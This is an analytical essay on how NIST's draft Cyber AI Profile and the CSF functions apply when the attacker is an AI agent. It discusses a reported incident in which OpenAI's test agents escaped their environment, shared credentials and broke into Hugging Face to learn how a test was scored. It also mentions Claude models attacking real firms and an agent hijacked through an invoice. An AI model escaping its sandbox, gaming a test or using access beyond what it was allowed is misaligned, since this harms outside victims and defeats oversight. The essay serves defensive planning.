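The attack on Hugging Face would have fallen into two columns. Hugging Face was defending itself against somebody else's AI, so it would have used Thwart. OpenAI was running the agents, so it would have used Secure, where several items describe measures that might have stopped them. One of these, PR.IR-01, would suggest separating the test environment from the internet. OpenAI had done this, but the separation failed.

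Most of the advice under Thwart would still apply to a rogue agent, since a company patches its servers the same way whoever is attacking. The advice is less suited to explaining the attack. Investigators looking for an adversary who used AI may search for a motive such as money or espionage, but the agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

The Secure column also has a gap when an organization's own agent harms someone outside the organization. Its advice on response plans (ID.IM-04) is to reduce what the model can access, find the problem in the logs and restore an earlier version, which is sensible for the organization running the agent. But notifying others (RS.CO-02) has priority 3 and no AI-specific advice, although the victim may need to know most urgently.

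The draft also covers no more of interdiction and chokepoint denial than the Core does. It has no outcome for AI companies or cloud providers whose customers attack other people. It does include one chokepoint inside the organization. Under DE.CM-09, Megas and colleagues warn that attackers may use the victim's own computing power, and they advise monitoring for this. That could matter for a rogue agent, which needs somewhere to run, but the draft gives the outcome priority 2.

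### Comments and the wait for a new draft

NIST released the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST said that more than 6,500 people had joined its community of interest by the release. It planned to publish a fuller version, the initial public draft, during 2026.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reported that two of its initiatives, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, favoured creating the Profile. It called the CSF widely accepted and adopted, and welcomed guidance that builds on it. This is a practical argument, because organizations that already have a CSF Profile can add AI to it without learning another scheme, but it is not evidence that the scheme suits the problem.

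NIST discussed the draft at a workshop on 14 January 2026. According to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, NIST IR 8607), participants wanted consistent terms for AI, more specific guidance with examples, and a Profile that stays stable over time. The last two are hard to combine, since specific advice about AI goes out of date quickly. None of the themes in the summary is about agents that attack without anyone directing them.

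Three online working sessions followed, on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May. The first was partly about clarifying the priorities and their accompanying remarks, according to NIST (2026). The other two dealt with extending the technical content and making the Profile easier to use.

These discussions all took place before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the industry began to report similar cases. In mid-November, NIST's project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no later draft, so NIST can still take the year's incidents into account.

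### Why the Profile has a new name

An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. By the next day, NIST had retitled its general topic page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). The project page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile* and uses the term "Generative SI" for programs that generate text and images.

The only published draft still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, and its contents have not changed. The new name, Cyber SI Profile, could mislead readers because researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Megas and colleagues deliberately left AI undefined so that their advice would apply broadly, and their examples include search engines and scheduling systems. A reader who expects the profile to explain how to defend against a superhuman attacker will mostly find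 advice on updates, training and access rights.

### NIST's other work on agents

NIST is also writing Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, a companion series to the Profile. An overlay selects controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to a particular situation. Megas and colleagues list planned overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, and agents, with separate use cases for a single agent and for several agents working together. Shortly before the January workshop, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay.

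The overlays should be more concrete than the Profile. For example, SP 800-53 has a control on least privilege (AC-06), which the Profile links to PR.AA-05. An overlay for a single agent could explain how that control applies to one that handles invoices. It might let the agent read invoices and prepare payments, but require a person to approve each new payee.

The guidance would also have to cover what agents may pass to one another. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and credentials through a shared software store, so limiting each agent separately would not have been enough.

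NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026). The agenda in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) also lists a project on agent identities. If others could check agents' identities, a victim might be able to find out whose agent was attacking it. Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it when it published its first account of the intrusion. However, an agent using stolen credentials would appear under somebody else's identity.

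The overlays are for people who build or use AI systems, so they assume that an agent has an owner who wants to control it. Following them still helps protect other people, because an agent that cannot leave its test environment cannot attack anyone outside it. But potential victims have to rely on the owner to follow the guidance, which is voluntary for most companies, and the owner would suffer only part of the harm if the agent escaped.

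## Which functions still work when the attacker is an AI agent?

All six functions keep some of their value against an AI agent. Protect keeps the most, because an agent using an account without payroll access is blocked from payroll just as a person would be. Respond is under the most strain, because defenders may have only minutes or seconds to contain an intrusion. Govern loses some force against a rogue agent, because there is no criminal or government behind the agent to deter.

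Organizations make their own assumptions about attackers when they implement the functions, and some of these are wrong when the attacker is an AI agent. NIST does not state which assumptions about attackers each function depends on.

### Govern: whom to hold responsible

Directors who decide how much risk to accept (GV.RM-02) need some idea of who might attack them and why. AI agents may make small companies, such as the wholesaler from the ransomware example, worth attacking. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that human attackers have to be selective because they can manage only so many intrusions, while agents could pursue thousands of targets at once. The wholesaler therefore has reason to doubt that skilled criminals would rather attack a bank. A criminal with agents still wants money, though,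 and the police can still make an arrest.

A rogue agent has no operator to arrest, and its motive may be one that no board would anticipate. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored.

Regulators can fine the companies that built and ran the agent, and customers can write security terms into contracts with them (GV.SC-05), so deterrence can work on the developer even if it has no effect on the agent. This fails if the agent uses a model that anyone can download and runs on stolen computing power, since there may be no company to fine.

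Govern also matters more in one respect, because leaders have to decide beforehand who may act in an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test run in June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. A rule that an agent must stop whenever it reaches the internet without permission would have required the staff to stop the run.

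### Identify: an agent can be both asset and threat

Under Identify, an organization lists its assets (ID.AM) and, separately, the threats it faces (ID.RA-03). Its own AI agent belongs on both lists. Suppose the wholesaler uses an agent to process invoices. A criminal could direct the agent by hiding instructions in an invoice that tell it to send out the customer list. The agent could also go rogue without anyone wanting it to, for example by finding an administrator's password in an old file and using it to finish an invoice it was stuck on.

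Companies already have assets like this in their employees, and ID.RA-03 covers internal as well as external threats. The Identify function therefore still works, provided the inventory records more about an agent than it would about a printer, including who is responsible for the agent, which credentials it holds, and how to switch it off.

Agents that belong to other people are harder to list. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that each agent present an agent ID to every service it uses. The ID would name the agent's operator, model and permissions, and a registry could confirm or cancel the ID. They would start with critical infrastructure, where operators are large enough to make others adopt the system.

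They concede that agents running on an attacker's own computers will mostly carry no ID, and that an ID doesn't show whether an agent has been hijacked. IDs would help most with agents run by legitimate companies, and every rogue agent documented so far has been one of these. Once most honest agents carry an ID, a missing one also becomes a reason to examine an agent more closely.

### Protect: limits that bind any attacker

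An attacker who steals a clerk's password can open only what the clerk could open, however clever they are (PR.AA-05). An AI agent may find a way around an access limit faster than a person would, but its intelligence does not help it get past a limit that works.

Installing updates (PR.PS-02) is less reliable because it depends on there being time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack on it. Agents shorten that time, or remove it by finding flaws themselves, and the company then has to rely on its other defences.

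Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how much other defences can help. If an attacker makes *N* independent attempts to get past *k* defences, each of which fails with probability *f*, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *f*^*k*)^*N*. With ten defences that each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance of a breach in five attempts is 0.1 percent. If AI makes 5,000 attempts possible, the chance rises to about 66 percent. Adding nine more defences with the same failure rate brings it back below 0.1 percent.

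So the defender can offset a thousandfold increase in attacks with less than a doubling of defences. Lohn assumes that the attempts are independent, which is pessimistic for today's worms and botnets, because they try the same trick everywhere and their attempts usually all fail if one does. The arithmetic also treats the defences as independent, which is optimistic, because one administrator's password may open five of them. Nineteen separate defences would also be a lot for a wholesaler to run, and Lohn notes that each may slow down or annoy the staff.

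### Detect: what marks an agent's activity

Detection tools mostly look for known threats or unusual behaviour. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to weaken both methods. They cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour, so a tool that searches for the old code finds nothing. An agent that uses ordinary administration software may also look like one of the company's own agents.

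An attacker can divide the work among several AI companies so that no single provider sees the whole plan, although the victim still sees every step that touches its own network. In one experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, researchers succeeded in producing malicious code 43 percent of the time when they split the task between two models, and 3 percent when they used either alone.

An agent may reveal itself by issuing commands faster than anyone can type, working through the night, or trying a new method moments after the last one fails. Defenders can also set up decoys for agents, such as a fake server with a password in plain view.

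An agent could hide by working slowly and keeping office hours, as Lohn notes human attackers already do to avoid setting off alerts. But slowing to a human pace would give defenders back the time they lost to its speed. An agent that doesn't identify its targets as real, like the Claude models that treated real companies as part of an exercise, has less reason to hide.

Scale can also work against the attacker. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn argues that more attempts mean more chances of discovery, and that each discovery may help defenders trace the attack to its source. He models attackers who learn from failure. Suppose they face 15 defences, each defence takes 20 attempts on average to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of discovery. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through unnoticed is then under 5 percent. Doubling the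 detection rate reduces it to about one in 100 million. If agents are stealthy enough to push the rate down to 1 percent, however, a breach is almost certain. Scale therefore helps defenders only if they detect at least a small share of what agents do.

### Respond: containing the agent in time

Containment (RS.MI-01) works only if

time to detect + time to contain < time to spread.

*BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 29 minutes between an attacker's first access and its move to a second machine. The fastest case on record took 27 seconds. These figures cover intrusions in general, not only those by AI agents.

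The table compares two companies whose detectors check the logs once a minute. One leaves the response to analysts, and the other lets a program cut off a suspicious laptop. The defenders' times are invented.

| | Staffed by people | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the intrusion | up to 1 minute | up to 1 minute |
| Judging the alert | 25 minutes | almost none |
| Cutting off the laptop | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
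| Total | 30 to 31 minutes | 10 to 70 seconds |
| If the attacker spreads in 29 minutes | too late | in time |
| If the attacker spreads in 27 seconds | too late | in time in about 28% of cases |

The analysts are a minute or two too slow to stop the average attacker, so one more person on the shift might be enough. Extra staff would not help against the fastest attacker, and even the automated company usually fails to stop it. Cutting off the laptop takes ten seconds, so the detector has to run within the first 17 seconds, but it runs only once every 60.

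The deadline also depends on what the defenders are trying to prevent. OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to control of several clusters, so a 31-minute response would have come well before that. A company where nobody reads alerts between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. would have been about an hour too late if the attack had started at 6 p.m.

Lohn's model shows why speed matters so much when defenders rely on catching the attacker along the way. If defenders discover intruders at rate λ and an intruder needs time τ for each defence, the chance of getting past *k* defences unnoticed is e^(−λτ*k*). With five defences and λτ equal to 1, that chance is 0.7 percent. If the attacker becomes ten times faster and the defenders do not, it rises to 61 percent. If both become ten times faster, it stays at 0.7 percent per attempt, but the attacker can make more attempts in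 a day.

Defenders can also slow the attacker down, which Lohn counts as one of their advantages. They can limit how fast anyone can copy files, lock accounts after failed logins, or require a person to approve each new administrator, so that an agent has to wait.

Automated containment risks acting on false alarms. Boboila and colleagues found that when a language model read raw security logs, only 3.8 percent of what it flagged was right. It was also 3.7 times too slow to keep up with incoming logs, and would have cost $37 million a year. A company that let such a system isolate machines would constantly have to reconnect healthy ones. Containment can be expensive even when the attack is real, as Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown showed. Disconnecting one laptop does little harm and is easy to reverse, so a program can reasonably do that alone. A person should still approve stopping a factory,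 and the directors can name that person in advance.

A fast response doesn't help if it targets the wrong thing. In one of Boboila and colleagues' tests, the attacker kept coming back with a stolen credential. A system of fixed rules ended the attacker's session each time, and would have kept doing so indefinitely. The language model they added took the earlier failures into account and blocked the credential instead.

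### Removing every copy

Containment may also be the last step a program can safely take. Boboila and colleagues give the example of the main administrator's account on a Windows network. Its password may be stored in scheduled tasks and service settings on many machines, and the company needs the account to recover. Changing the password during an attack could break all of those services at once. Defenders can restrict the account instead, but they have to keep the restriction until someone finds every place that uses the password.

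Megas and colleagues gave eradication (RS.MI-02) a priority of 3 and wrote that standard practices apply. The practices may be the same, but removing every copy of an agent gets harder as the number of copies grows. If responders remove each of *n* copies with probability *p*, independently of the others, they remove them all with probability *p*^*n*.

| Chance of removing each copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
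|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically none |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Responders who have a 99 percent chance of removing each copy would leave one of 100 behind on average, and would fail to remove them all more often than not. To have a 95 percent chance of removing all 100, they would need about a 99.95 percent chance of removing each one.

The assumption that each copy's removal is independent is doubtful, and it could make the estimated chance of removing every copy too low or too high. Copies often share something, such as a cloud account. If the 100 copies ran in five accounts and providers closed each account with 99 percent reliability, the chance of removing them all would be 95 percent. If they all ran in one account, it would be 99 percent. But copies can also watch one another, and if the loss of one prompts the rest to move, they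 become harder to remove.

Time also matters, because responders can search again. If the surviving copies did not spread, a second, equally good search would raise the chance of clearing all 100 copies from 37 percent to 99 percent. If the survivors multiplied back to 100 between searches, five searches would give only a 90 percent chance of ever clearing them. The real odds are probably worse, since the copies that survive a search are likely to be the best hidden.

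Hardware requirements limit *n*. Running one of the strongest models takes a server with several expensive AI chips, so it can't run on hijacked routers and video recorders as a botnet does. Smaller models run on cheaper machines but are weaker attackers. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, alias2-mini, on practice networks where an attacker proves its success by collecting hidden "flags". It collected none on one set of networks, where a larger model collected 67 of 164. On another network it collected one of 27. These results are from April, and small models are improving.

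The task can be bigger than the chip supply suggests, for two reasons. A stored copy of a model needs only disk space and does nothing until a person or program starts it. An agent that runs in one place can also leave ways back into many others. After an attack by the company's own agents, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 storage areas. If they had a 99 percent chance of dealing with each of those 333 items, their chance of getting them all would have been under 4 percent.

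The wholesaler only has to eradicate the agent from its own network, where *n* may be a handful of machines and accounts, so it can achieve RS.MI-02 even while other copies run elsewhere.

Recover works much as it does after any attack. Offline backups restore files no matter who locked the originals, and checking the backups first (RC.RP-03) catches tampering by an agent as well as by a person. Declaring recovery complete (RC.RP-06) too early is riskier, because an AI attacker can return within minutes through any entrance the technicians missed. Somani and colleagues warn of a more extreme case, in which an AI has taken control of so many resources before anyone notices that containment no longer works. A company's recovery plan can't do much in that case.

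### Directed and rogue agents compared

Some responses work on only one of the two kinds of attacker.

| Measure | Agent that people direct | Rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Arresting the operator | Stops the attacks, unless accomplices can run the agent | There is no operator to arrest |
| Asking the developer for help | Useful if the attacker relies on the developer's service | Very useful, because the developer wants it stopped and may hold its logs |
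| Closing its model account | Works until the operator gets another | Can end the attack if the agent has no copy elsewhere |
| Removing all running copies | The operator can start new ones | Ends the attack, unless something starts a stored copy |
| Limits on access, backups | Work | Work |

When a criminal directs the agent, arresting the criminal can remove the need to find every copy, because copies that depend on the criminal's accounts and payments will stop when those do. With a rogue agent, defenders have to remove every copy unless the developer still runs the model and can switch it off, as the developer could in every documented case.

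### Assigning defensive AI agents to the functions

If only automated defenders are fast enough, organizations need to decide which functions to automate. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) matches four types of agent to the six functions. Reactive agents respond at once to a trigger, cognitive agents plan and reason, hybrid agents do both, and learning agents adjust to experience. The table gives Malatji's suggestions for the simplest type and the most adaptable.

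| Function | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Enforce fixed policies | Refine policies as conditions change |
| Identify | Scan for known assets and new devices | Update risk profiles |
| Protect | Enforce access rules | Learn how users normally behave |
| Detect | Raise alerts on known signatures | Adjust the thresholds for alerts |
| Respond | Block addresses and isolate machines | Learn from each incident |
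| Recover | Run scripts that restore systems | Improve recovery plans |

Malatji finds a use for every type under every function, so the scheme doesn't rule out any combination. It may still help a security manager see that a simple program is enough to isolate a laptop. Malatji acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme in a working organization.

*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) recommends building several specialized agents, each for one function or part of one. The training methods studied work better when an agent has fewer actions to choose from, and a security team can replace a small agent without disturbing the others. The article lists the functions, but it reports that existing training environments offer actions only in detection, response and recovery, and it leaves open which other tasks to automate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and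 Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the article does when it describes the recommendation as a mapping of agents to all six functions.

Oesch and colleagues also show how a simulation can make a defender look better than it is. In a widely used training environment, the defending agent sees everything the attacker does. When they substituted more realistic detection rates, such as 15 percent for a new process and 5 percent for a new session, the agents' performance varied with the rates chosen. They warn that an agent trained with the wrong rates may fail on a real network. In 2024 nobody was using such agents in practice.

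Language models have since made defensive agents more capable, and this year's tests used working networks rather than simulations:

- Boboila and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack on two practice networks that included industrial equipment. In an attack whose traces were too faint for fixed rules, the rules alone lost all five of the targets they were protecting, and the version with a language model saved all five.
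- Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, ran 18 trials against a copy of a known ransomware attack. The agents contained it in 13. In four their output was in a form that the system had to reject, and in one they chose to do nothing.
- Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues set AI defenders against AI attackers. On practice networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker's success fell from 100 percent to zero with the best defensive arrangement. In a more complex business scenario the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45 percent and slowed the attacker threefold.

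These are good results for Protect, Detect and Respond, but they give little evidence about complete removal or recovery, which *SecRespond* (2026) was designed to measure. Its 52 test items include restoring files the intruder altered, blocking the intruder's addresses, and judging whether the clean-up is complete. Boboila and colleagues also left out attackers who study the defender and adapt to it, or who attack the defending agent itself. Attacks on the defending agent matter because one arrangement that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested gave a single defender full control of every machine. An attacker who hijacked it would have the same control, so a defensive agent needs its own entry in the list of threats.

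### Delay, Defend, Detect, Disrupt

Mittelsteadt and colleagues sort defences against offensive agents into four layers instead of the framework's six functions. Delay slows the spread of dangerous AI abilities, Defend makes targets harder to attack, Detect finds agents' activity, and Disrupt raises attackers' costs and disables their agents.

| Layer | Closest parts of the CSF | What has no counterpart there |
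|---|---|---|
| Delay | None | Deciding who may use the most capable models |
| Defend | Protect, and finding flaws under Identify | Fixing widely used software on everyone's behalf |
| Detect | Detect, threat intelligence (ID.RA-02), sharing information (RS.CO-03) | A registry of agent IDs, and an exchange that combines what AI and cloud companies see |
| Disrupt | Containment and eradication inside the organization | Action against the attacker's computers, accounts and money |

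The layers have room for interdiction and chokepoint denial, which the CSF leaves out, partly because the two are written for different readers. Governments share responsibility for nine of the 12 recommendations that Mittelsteadt and colleagues make, whereas NIST writes for individual organizations.

The paper puts detection first for three reasons. Defenders have to know about an intrusion before they can sort it, adapt to it or shut down the attacker's servers. Researchers understand very little about what agents' attacks look like. And governments have almost no data on how common such attacks are, so they can't tell how much to spend on the problem. The last two are good reasons to fund research, but they don't show that a hospital should buy monitoring before backups. The paper itself notes that some measures, such as writing secure code, work without detection.

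They also rely on Lohn's finding that a small improvement in detection sharply reduces the attacker's chances. But in his model, doubling the number of defences, or the number of attempts it takes to break each one, helps about as much as doubling the detection rate. The model therefore supports layered defence in general, and the choice among the three should depend on which is cheapest to improve.

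Tests and incidents suggest that detection alone may achieve little. In the business scenario that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran, the small model alias2-mini detected the attacker in a tenth of the time the larger model took. But alias2-mini then failed to replace the stolen credentials and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. OpenAI's alert in June did not stop its agents either.

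This scheme has no separate layer for two of the CSF's functions, Govern and Recover. An organisation still needs Govern to decide who may act on an alert, and Recover to absorb the damage whenever the other layers fail.
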